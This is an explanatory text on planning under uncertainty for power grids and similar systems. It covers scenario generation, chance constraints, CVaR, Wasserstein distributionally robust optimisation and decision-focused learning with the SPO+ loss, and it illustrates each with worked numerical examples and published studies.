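A scenario has to describe a whole day across the whole system. Suppose a site's load is 100 kW in every hour of an ordinary day and 120 kW in every hour of a cold one, and one day in ten is cold. The load in any given hour is then 100 kW with probability 0.9 and 120 kW with probability 0.1. A forecaster could predict all 24 hourly distributions, and so all their quantiles, exactly.

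If the planner draws each hour separately from its own distribution, the scenarios overstate the daily peak. At least one hour reaches 120 kW in 92 per cent of the scenarios, but on only 10 per cent of real days. The average peak is 118 kW in the scenarios and 102 kW in reality.

Drawing the hours separately exaggerates the risk of a high peak charge, but it also makes long periods of high load look almost impossible. If the site may draw only 100 kW from the grid, a battery must supply the rest. In the scenarios, a battery that starts the day with 140 kWh is enough 99.8 per cent of the time, because few simulated days have more than seven cold hours. On a real cold day, the site needs 480 kWh from the battery, so it would run out.

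Location matters for the same reason. One weather front can stop all the wind farms in a region at once, but scenarios that treat the farms as independent will show some making up for others. A simple way to preserve these patterns is to take the forecast errors for every hour and site from one past day and add them to tomorrow's forecast. However, this can only reproduce patterns that have already occurred.

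Fusco and colleagues scaled the load at every bus by the same random factor, but drew a new factor for each hour. Real forecast errors often last for several hours, so their solution times are more informative about computing than about the value of stochastic planning. *The Value of Stochastic Programming in Day-Ahead and Intraday Generation Unit Commitment* (2015), a study based on the British grid, found that the method was worthwhile only after the scenario generator was changed to match the actual errors in wind forecasts.

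### Limiting the bad outcomes

A low average can hide a disaster. Two common alternatives control the chance of a bad outcome or its size.

A chance constraint requires a plan to meet its limits with at least a given probability:

P(the plan meets the limits) ≥ 1 − ε.

For the depot whose load forecast error was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 kW, a 95 per cent chance of staying below one limit requires a margin of 8.2 kW. If the depot had ten independent limits, a 95 per cent chance of meeting them all would require a margin of 12.8 kW on each.

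Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share α of cases. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, use a standard formula that lets a solver minimise it:

CVaR = minimum over τ of τ + (1/α) E[max(cost − τ, 0)].

In the next example, a firm has a daily budget of $250 and can choose one of three plans.

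| Plan | Daily cost | Average | Chance of exceeding $250 | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 on 96% of days, $260 on 4% | $106.40 | 4% | $228 |
| B | $100 on 99% of days, $900 on 1% | $108 | 1% | $260 |
| C | $112 every day | $112 | 0% | $112 |

Plan A has the lowest average cost. If the firm allows at most a 2 per cent chance of exceeding the budget, it must rule out A, and B is the cheaper of the remaining two. If the firm minimises CVaR instead, it chooses C.

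Minimising the average cost suits a decision that a firm repeats often, as long as the firm can afford the bad days. A chance constraint suits limits where any violation does the same harm, such as a fuse that cuts off the site, or a contract that specifies how often a supplier may fail. CVaR is better when the size of the violation matters, because a chance constraint with a $250 limit treats a cost of $251 the same as one of $900. CVaR also limits the probability of a violation, because if the average of the worst 5 per cent of costs is at most $250, the cost can exceed $250 at most 5 per cent of the time.

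CVaR is also usually easier to compute than a chance constraint. With a finite number of scenarios, it keeps a linear program linear, whereas a chance constraint generally needs a binary variable for each scenario. Both depend heavily on rare cases. With 100 scenarios, the worst 5 per cent is only five scenarios, so a few unusual draws can change the plan.

### A demand that no scenario contained

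The firm buying capacity assigned equal probabilities to demands of 100 and 140, and bought 140. Under the newsvendor rule, 140 is still the better choice whenever the true probability of high demand is above 0.2, so the decision is robust to a large error in the probabilities.

A capacity of 140 protects the firm less well against a demand of 180, which no scenario included. The firm would pay 1,400 for capacity and 2,000 for the 40 missing units, a total of 3,400. If there is really a 10 per cent chance that demand is 180, and the chance that it is 140 is 10 percentage points lower than assumed, a capacity of 140 is still best, but its average cost is 1,600 instead of the predicted 1,400. If the shift is 30 percentage points, a capacity of 180 is better because it costs 1,800, compared with an average of 2,000 for a capacity of 140.

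Distributionally robust optimisation guards against such errors by considering a set 𝒫 of distributions, called the ambiguity set, and solving

minimise over x [maximum over Q in 𝒫 of the average cost of x under Q].

Optimising against the worst distribution in 𝒫 is ordinary stochastic optimisation if 𝒫 contains only the forecast. It is robust optimisation if 𝒫 contains every distribution on an uncertainty set, because the worst distribution then puts all its probability on the worst outcome. Herbert Scarf studied a newsvendor problem using this worst-distribution approach in 1958.

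Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn include every distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of the distribution of the past data. This distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, measured as the probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. Moving 10 per cent of the probability from 140 to 180 gives a distance of 0.1 × 40, or 4, so a radius of 4 includes the distribution that surprised the firm.

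The table shows the best capacity and its worst-case average cost for three radii.

| Radius | If demand has no upper limit | If demand cannot exceed 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140, costing 1,400 | 140, costing 1,400 |
| 4 | 140, costing 1,600 | 140, costing 1,600 |
| 10 | 140, costing 1,900 | 180, costing 1,800 |

Without an upper limit on demand, a larger radius r raises the predicted cost but never changes the plan. The worst distribution moves a tiny probability to an enormous demand, where each unit of movement adds almost 50 to the average cost, whatever capacity the firm has bought. The predicted cost of every plan therefore rises by 50r. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that this happens for newsvendor costs in general, and suggest that it could explain why sample average approximation does so well on them. With a limit of 180, extra capacity can remove the risk, and the firm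 should buy it once r exceeds 8.

### The guarantee and the radius

Suppose the past data are independent draws from the distribution that will also produce the future, and extreme values are sufficiently rare. If r is large enough for the ambiguity set to contain that distribution with probability 1 − β, then

P(the plan's true average cost ≤ its worst-case average cost) ≥ 1 − β.

If a set of distributions contains the true one, the maximum average over the set cannot be below the true average. This guarantee limits how much worse the plan performs on average than predicted, but it doesn't ensure that the plan is close to the best one.

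For m uncertain quantities and N past observations, the theoretical radius for large samples is

r = [log(c₁/β) / (c₂N)] to the power 1/max(m, 2),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. With ten quantities, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say that this radius is too cautious in practice, partly because the guarantee can hold even when the set misses the true distribution. They recommend choosing r from the data instead. A planner who wants a low average cost can use cross-validation. A planner who wants a dependable budget can resample the data many times and take the smallest radius for which the predicted cost is high enough in, say, 90 per cent of the samples.

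They tested these methods on a simulated market with ten assets, minimising a combination of the average loss and its CVaR. As the radius grew, results on new data first improved and then worsened. Portfolios with a cross-validated radius tended to do better than those from sample average approximation, which also overestimated how well its portfolios would perform. With a very large radius, the investment was split equally among the assets, which is the 1/N rule that had been so hard to beat on real returns. The best radius shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it took only about four times as much data.

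Later theory has moved closer to that result. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a radius proportional to 1/√N is enough for some structured problems, such as linear models, and a 2023 result by Gao gives guarantees that do not weaken as the number of uncertain quantities grows. However, *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) notes that earlier work had not recovered the original exact guarantee at this smaller radius in a general setting. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) addresses how to choose the distribution at the centre of the set as well as the radius.

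A radius that shrinks with more data protects against having too few observations, but not against a future that differs from the past. To protect against such a change, a planner needs a radius that stays above zero however long the record is. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* describes work from 2023 that gives guarantees for such radii.

### Savings compared with what?

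Grid operators have long dealt with forecast errors by keeping plants in reserve, so the value of a stochastic model depends on how good their reserve rule already is. Suppose half of all days are calm, with a 2 per cent chance of high demand, and half are unsettled, with a 20 per cent chance. The table gives the average extra cost of four ways to decide whether to start the slow plant.

| Method | Calm day | Unsettled day | Overall average |
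|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the forecast as exact | $800 | $8,000 | $4,400 |
| Always keep 100 MW in reserve | $2,240 | $4,400 | $3,320 |
| Keep 100 MW in reserve on unsettled days | $800 | $4,400 | $2,600 |
| Stochastic model | $800 | $4,400 | $2,600 |

The stochastic model cuts the extra cost by 41 per cent compared with no reserve and by 22 per cent compared with a fixed reserve, but saves nothing compared with a reserve that varies with the weather.

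Published estimates of the savings from stochastic optimisation vary for the same reason. *Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization for Low-Carbon Dispatch in a Combined Energy System* (2024) reports a cost 13 per cent lower than with deterministic planning, but the deterministic plan ignored uncertainty in wind and solar output and covered one typical day, while the stochastic plan covered nine scenarios. The British study compared its stochastic model with the best deterministic method identified, on a simulated grid with transmission limits, pumped storage and reserves. Over two years of repeated planning, the stochastic model saved 0.3 per cent of generation costs when scheduling a day ahead, and less when scheduling within the day.

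That is a small share, but it would be worth $30 million a year on a grid that spends $10 billion a year on generation. It would also be easy to lose to approximation error, since the 2 per cent error from planning on five representative scenarios is more than six times as large, although it was measured on a different network.

Deterministic planning can even do better than stochastic planning. Botterud and Zhou found that a deterministic model with a reserve based on each day's uncertainty slightly outperformed a stochastic model without extra reserves. Morales-España, Ramírez-Elizondo and Hobbs (2017) found that describing the plants better could matter more than treating uncertainty better. Conventional models schedule the energy each plant produces in an hour, which can hide how quickly its output has to change within that hour. A deterministic model that scheduled power from moment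 to moment could outperform even an idealised stochastic model that scheduled hourly energy.

Other results are more favourable to stochastic methods. *Systematic Evaluation of Stochastic Methods in Power System Scheduling and Dispatch* found that deterministic methods tended to cost more because they scheduled larger reserves, although they needed far less computing. *Stochastic Optimal Power Flow for Real-Time Management of Distributed Renewable Generation* (2021), the final report of a US government research project, reports a saving of more than 6 per cent on a model of PJM's grid. That test covered a single hour and added enough hypothetical wind farms to supply half the power, so it shows what might be saved on a grid with much more wind than PJM had at the time.

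### What grid operators use

Recent work by operators suggests that full stochastic models are still mostly at the research or trial stage. The New York grid operator has a tool for committing extra plants when conditions depart from the day-ahead schedule. Zhang and Kumar (2026), of that operator, write that the tool lacks quantitative measures of short-term risk, and propose adding a probabilistic assessment. In Texas, ERCOT's *Security Constrained Unit Commitment* (2025) describes growing reliance on batteries to cover forecast errors and plant failures within the day, although the average battery can run for only 1.5 hours.

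The US research project also built a prototype for MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. The prototype was designed to advise operators by planning over many weighted scenarios together. According to the project's report, existing tools separately solved at most two or three cases, such as low, medium and high demand. Separate solutions may start different plants, and they don't show which choice is best when the operator has to commit before knowing which case will occur.

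Computing time is one obstacle, since PJM's network has more than 10,000 buses and the largest network Fusco and colleagues tested had 118. It is a smaller obstacle when adjusting the output of plants that are already running, which the US project did in less than five minutes with a stochastic model of PJM's full network. Deciding which plants to start is harder because each choice is yes or no.

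Operators also have simpler alternatives. In 2016, MISO introduced a product that pays plants to be ready to change their output within 10 minutes, and it added a 30-minute version in 2021. California's operator has a similar product. *On the Viability of Stochastic Economic Dispatch* (2023) accepts that these products improve reliability but argues, citing a 2013 study by Wang and Hobbs, that stochastic models perform better. An operator that already has such products and well-chosen reserves would gain less from switching to stochastic models, and would still have to produce scenarios that match its real forecast errors.

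## Training the forecast on the cost of the decision

Robust and stochastic optimisation change the optimisation model, whereas decision-focused learning changes only how the forecaster fits the forecasting model. It minimises the average regret over past cases instead of the average squared error used in ordinary training. A forecasting model that is too simple for its data will make errors somewhere, and decision-focused training is meant to put them where they do not change the plan.

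### Why regret is hard to minimise

Most forecasting models are trained using gradients. The computer calculates how a slight change in each of the model's settings would change the loss, then adjusts the settings to lower it. Regret rarely provides a useful gradient. On the day when the depot's prices turned out to be 22 cents in hour 1 and 19 cents in hour 2, the regret depends only on the sign of d, the forecast price for hour 1 minus the forecast price for hour 2. It is $3 whenever d is negative and zero whenever d is positive. Moving d from −1 to −0.9 leaves the regret at $3, so the gradient is zero. At d = 0 the regret jumps, so the gradient is undefined. Every linear or integer program whose plan jumps between corners has the same problem.

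Elmachtoub and Grigas show that minimising regret includes, as a special case, minimising the number of errors in a yes-or-no classification, which can be intractable. They also point out that if the forecast is zero for every price, all plans tie for best, so a loss that assumed we pick the tied plan that turns out best would reward this useless forecast. Their loss therefore assumes we pick the one that turns out worst.

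### From regret to SPO+

Their solution is to minimise SPO+, which is convex as well as being an upper bound on regret. Suppose the cost is linear, so that a plan x costs cx. Write x̂ for the plan chosen from the forecast ĉ, and v(ĉ) for its forecast cost ĉx̂. For any number α,

regret = (c − αĉ)x̂ + αv(ĉ) − v(c).

The first step replaces x̂ with whichever feasible plan makes the first term largest:

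regret ≤ max over x of (c − αĉ)x + αv(ĉ) − v(c).

For a linear program with a bounded feasible set, nothing is lost here if α is large enough. Elmachtoub and Grigas fix α at 2, which loosens the bound. The term v(ĉ) is still concave, so they replace it with ĉx(c), the forecast cost of the plan that is best in hindsight. That cost cannot be below v(ĉ), so the result is still an upper bound:

SPO+ = max over x of (c − 2ĉ)x + 2ĉx(c) − v(c).

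This is convex in ĉ, and one of its subgradients (a gradient that also exists at kinks) is

2[x(c) − x(2ĉ − c)].

To compute SPO+, the solver finds the best plan for the costs 2ĉ − c. Training then raises the forecast prices of whatever that plan uses and lowers those of whatever the hindsight plan uses. For the depot, SPO+ is 3 − 2d dollars, or zero if that is negative.

| Forecast price gap d | Regret | SPO+ |
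|---|---|---|
| −1 cent | $3 | $5.00 |
| −0.1 cents | $3 | $3.20 |
| 0.1 cents | $0 | $2.80 |
| 1.5 cents | $0 | $0 |

SPO+ falls steadily as the forecast improves, even after the forecast leads to the right choice of hour, until the forecast gap reaches 1.5 cents, half the true gap.

With unlimited data and a forecasting model flexible enough to fit anything, minimising SPO+ also minimises regret if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean and one plan is uniquely best at the mean. Symmetry alone is not enough, as an example adapted from Elmachtoub and Grigas shows. A firm can take project A, project B or neither. The profits are equally likely to be 2 for A and −1 for B, or 0 for A and 1 for B, so A earns 1 on average and B earns 0. The average SPO+ loss is 2 if the firm forecasts these means, but it is also 2 if the firm forecasts 0.25 for A and 0.5 for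 B and therefore chooses B. Least squares would find the true means. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) adds bounds on how much regret can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum.

### A worse forecast that picks the better route

A driver can choose a motorway, which always takes 30 minutes, or a town road, which takes 20 minutes unless traffic is at the highest of four equally common levels. The model that forecasts the town road's travel time has to be a straight line.

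| Traffic level | Actual time | Least-squares forecast | SPO+ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | −15 |
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 36 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 | 48 | 45 |

The least-squares line has a root mean squared error of 11 minutes, but a driver who follows it takes the motorway at level 2, which wastes 10 minutes. The SPO+ line has an error of 21 minutes and predicts a travel time of minus 15 minutes when the road is empty, but a driver who follows it takes the faster route every time.

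Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with 20 past observations, in which the lines with no regret look nothing like the data. They suggest mixing the two losses to avoid such odd forecasts. In the example above, a line that predicts 9, 19, 29 and 39 minutes would also lead to the correct choice every time, with an error of only 13 minutes.

The same reasoning applies to choosing which data to collect. Liu warns against simply collecting data where the forecast is most uncertain. If the town road takes between 5 and 25 minutes at some hour, its time is very uncertain, but the driver should take it anyway, so more data about it would not change the decision.

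### Other ways to get a gradient

Another family of methods smooths the optimiser. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cent to the depot's price gap and average the results. With a gap of −1 cent, the optimiser chooses hour 1 in 84 per cent of draws, and the average regret is $2.52. This average changes gradually with the forecast, so it has a useful gradient. Learned losses replace the solver with a neural network trained to predict the cost of acting on a forecast. Ranking losses use a stored set of feasible plans and penalise a forecast that ranks their costs in the wrong order.

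*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) obtains the gradient of regret from the gradient of the squared error by filtering out the part of the error that does not affect the decision. For example, if a depot must buy 100 kWh in total, an error shared by every hour's price does not affect when it should buy. The paper also notes that smoothed and surrogate losses can differ from true regret, and that many of them suit only linear costs.

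Training can be slow because SPO+ solves an optimisation problem for each past case on every pass through the data. With 1,000 cases, 100 passes and one second per problem, the solving alone takes about 28 hours. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to avoid this repeated solving.

### When the forecasting model is too simple

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on routes through a 5 × 5 grid with 40 road segments. Travel costs depended on five predictors through a polynomial of degree 1 to 8. The SPO+ and least-squares models were both linear, so a higher degree made them a worse approximation of the true relationship. At degrees 1 and 2 the two methods performed about equally, with least squares slightly ahead when the data were noisy. At higher degrees SPO+ generally had the lowest regret. Random forests, which can learn curved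 relationships, matched SPO+ with 5,000 training cases but did worse with 100 or 1,000.

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, compared SPO+ with least squares for three kinds of forecasting model, and a flexible model did better. They used a grid of the same size, a polynomial of degree 5 and up to 1,000 cases.

| Forecasting model | Lower regret | How well the better method did |
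|---|---|---|
| Correct polynomial terms | least squares | regret close to zero |
| Straight lines only | SPO+ | still poor in absolute terms |
| Flexible kernel model | least squares | slightly worse than with the correct terms |

Both studies found that SPO+ helps a linear model that is badly wrong, but they differ on whether a better forecasting model would help more. The choice of flexible model probably explains much of the disagreement, because the kernel method suits smooth relationships like these polynomials, whereas random forests learn them slowly. A planner who needs a simple model, perhaps because staff have to understand it, has a stronger reason to use SPO+ than one who can use any model.

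### Why ordinary fitting can learn faster

Hu and colleagues explain the advantage of least squares with a one-dimensional example. A planner must choose −1 or 1, and the cost per unit is a predictor X, spread evenly between −1 and 1, plus noise with a variance of 1. The forecasting model is X − θ, where the true θ is 0, and an error in θ causes a regret of θ²/2. Least squares estimates θ with a variance of 1/n, so its average regret is

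1/(2n).

In simulations, directly minimising past costs reduced regret at a rate of only about n^(−2/3). Ten times as much data cuts regret by a factor of about 10 with least squares, but by a little under 5 with the direct method. The direct method extracts less information from each case because it uses only the decision each θ would have led to, whereas least squares uses the size of every error. Values of θ between the same two neighbouring observations of X lead to the same past decisions, so the direct method gives no basis for choosing between them.

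The general result depends on how often the best plan is nearly tied with another. If the chance that the gap is below δ shrinks in proportion to δ to the power a, regret falls at least as fast, apart from logarithmic factors, as

n to the power −(1 + a)/2 for least squares, and
n to the power −(1 + a)/(2 + a) for the direct method.

In the example, a = 1. If a = 0, near-ties can be as common as in the worst case, and both rates are 1/√n. These results hold only if the forecasting model can represent the true relationship.

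Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, reach a similar conclusion for nonlinear costs. If the model is correct and data are plentiful, fitting it before optimising is less likely than integrated fitting to produce regret above any given level. The ranking reverses if the model is wrong, because some regret then remains however much data there is, and integrated fitting leaves no more of it than separate fitting does.

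Both effects appear in the example of the firm that buys capacity at 10 a unit and loses 50 for each unit of unmet demand. Suppose the firm assumes that demand is normal with a standard deviation of 20, and estimates only the mean. It then buys about 17 units more than its estimate. Separate fitting uses the average of past demand as the estimate. Integrated fitting chooses the "mean" that would have minimised past cost, so the firm buys the 0.8 quantile of past demand. The table gives the approximate average regret.

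| True standard deviation | Separate, 50 observations | Integrated, 50 observations | Separate, 1,000 observations | Integrated, 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (model correct) | 2.8 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 22 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 62 | 11 | 55 | 0.6 |

When the assumption is only slightly wrong, separate fitting is better until the firm has about 160 observations. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that integrated fitting does better when the model is wrong enough, while separate fitting produces fewer very large regrets when the model is nearly correct. Since no model is exactly right, the choice depends on how wrong the model is and how much data the planner has.

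### Batteries in 199 homes

In *Decision-Focused Retraining of Forecast Models for Optimization Problems in Smart Energy Systems*, Beichter, Werling and colleagues (2024) tested a learned loss using data from Australian homes with solar panels. They gave each home a simulated 13.5 kWh battery. Each day an optimisation model used a forecast of the home's net load, its consumption minus its solar output, to schedule how much power it would exchange with the grid. The next day the battery charged or discharged to keep the exchange close to the schedule, and the home paid a heavy penalty for deviations.

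The optimisation has two levels and is not convex, so standard decision-focused methods do not apply. Beichter and colleagues first trained a neural network on data from other homes to predict the daily cost from the forecast, the actual load, the battery's charge and a few facts about the home. They then trained an ordinary forecasting model for each of the 199 test homes, and retrained it on a mixture of its original loss and the predicted cost, using the same cost network for every home. The original loss kept the forecasts similar to those in the cost network's training data.

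| Original training target | Daily cost before retraining | Daily cost after retraining | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | €7.11 | €6.22 | 13% |
| Mean squared error | €5.53 | €5.07 | 8% |
| 0.70 quantile | €4.60 | €4.49 | 2% |
| 0.75 quantile | €4.59 | €4.45 | 3% |
| 0.90 quantile | €11.14 | €8.82 | 21% |

Retraining lowered the average cost for every target tested. The headline improvement of "at least 7.29%" comes from the 0.75 quantile, where the average bill fell by only 3%. The 7.29% figure comes from dividing each home's saving by what that home would have paid with a perfect forecast.

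The choice of forecast target affected cost more than retraining did. Decisions based on an ordinary forecast of the 0.75 quantile, the load that the home should exceed a quarter of the time, cost 17 per cent less than decisions based on an ordinary forecast trained on squared error. They also cost less than decisions based on the squared-error forecast after retraining. A planner could try a few quantiles in the optimisation model before building a cost network, although Beichter and colleagues already knew from earlier work which quantiles were likely to suit this problem.

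### When the decision changes

A forecast fitted to one decision can be wrong for another. In the capacity example with a true standard deviation of 40, integrated fitting corrects for the wrong assumption by raising the forecast mean to about 137, although demand averages 120. This forecast works well as long as a shortage costs 50 a unit. If that cost falls to 20, the firm should buy the mean of 120 units, as it would with the ordinary forecast. The integrated forecast leads it to buy 137 instead, which raises its average cost by about 28.

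New options cause the same problem. If a bypass opens that always takes 15 minutes, the driver should use it at every traffic level. A driver relying on the least-squares line would wrongly take the town road at level 0, and one relying on the SPO+ line would do so at levels 0 and 1. Retraining would solve this, but it takes time, and somebody has to notice that the old forecast no longer fits.

Hu and colleagues consider this a major advantage of ordinary forecasts in decision support, where a person looks at the prediction and may ask what would happen under different constraints. A predicted travel time of −15 minutes doesn't help that person, or a dispatcher who has to tell a customer when the van will arrive.

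### Feasibility and stability

When the forecast enters the constraints, training needs a rule for repairing plans that turn out to be infeasible. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) measures regret after this repair, so the regret depends on the penalty the rule assigns to repairs. Suppose the depot's other load in hour 1 is 50 or 52 kW, and on days with 52 kW the rule moves the session to hour 2 without penalty. A forecast of 50 kW every day has no regret, because the repaired plan is always the best one. Yet the original plan is infeasible on every 52 kW day, and the staff have to move the session at short notice. Training can avoid this only if the regret includes a penalty for the disruption.

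Low regret does not make a plan stable either. A forecast that correctly identifies the cheaper hour, but by only a hundredth of a cent, has no regret, yet the next revision may reverse the order. SPO+ helps by favouring a wider gap on past cases, though it can also make the forecast more sensitive to its inputs. In the route example, the SPO+ line recommends a different route if the traffic reading at level 2 is just over a quarter of a level too high. The least-squares line switches routes at a point farther than that from all four levels.

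### Training for the bad days

Average regret can also hide rare, expensive mistakes. Suppose one forecasting model has a regret of $1 every day, and another has none on 95 per cent of days and $15 on the rest. The second has the lower average, 75 cents, so ordinary decision-focused training would select it. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) instead trains a point forecast to minimise the CVaR of regret, which is the average over the worst cases. Over the worst 5 per cent of days, that average is $1 for the first model and $15 for the second, so this method would select the first. The planner still solves an ordinary optimisation problem with a single forecast, which takes much less computation than planning over many scenarios.

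A low CVaR of regret does not protect against high costs, because regret can be zero on a day when every hour is expensive. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) instead combines the SPO approach with robust optimisation.

Training on the tail also leaves few past cases to learn from, and those may all come from one unusual season. A forecast fitted to them could do well if that season recurs but fail on other kinds of bad days.
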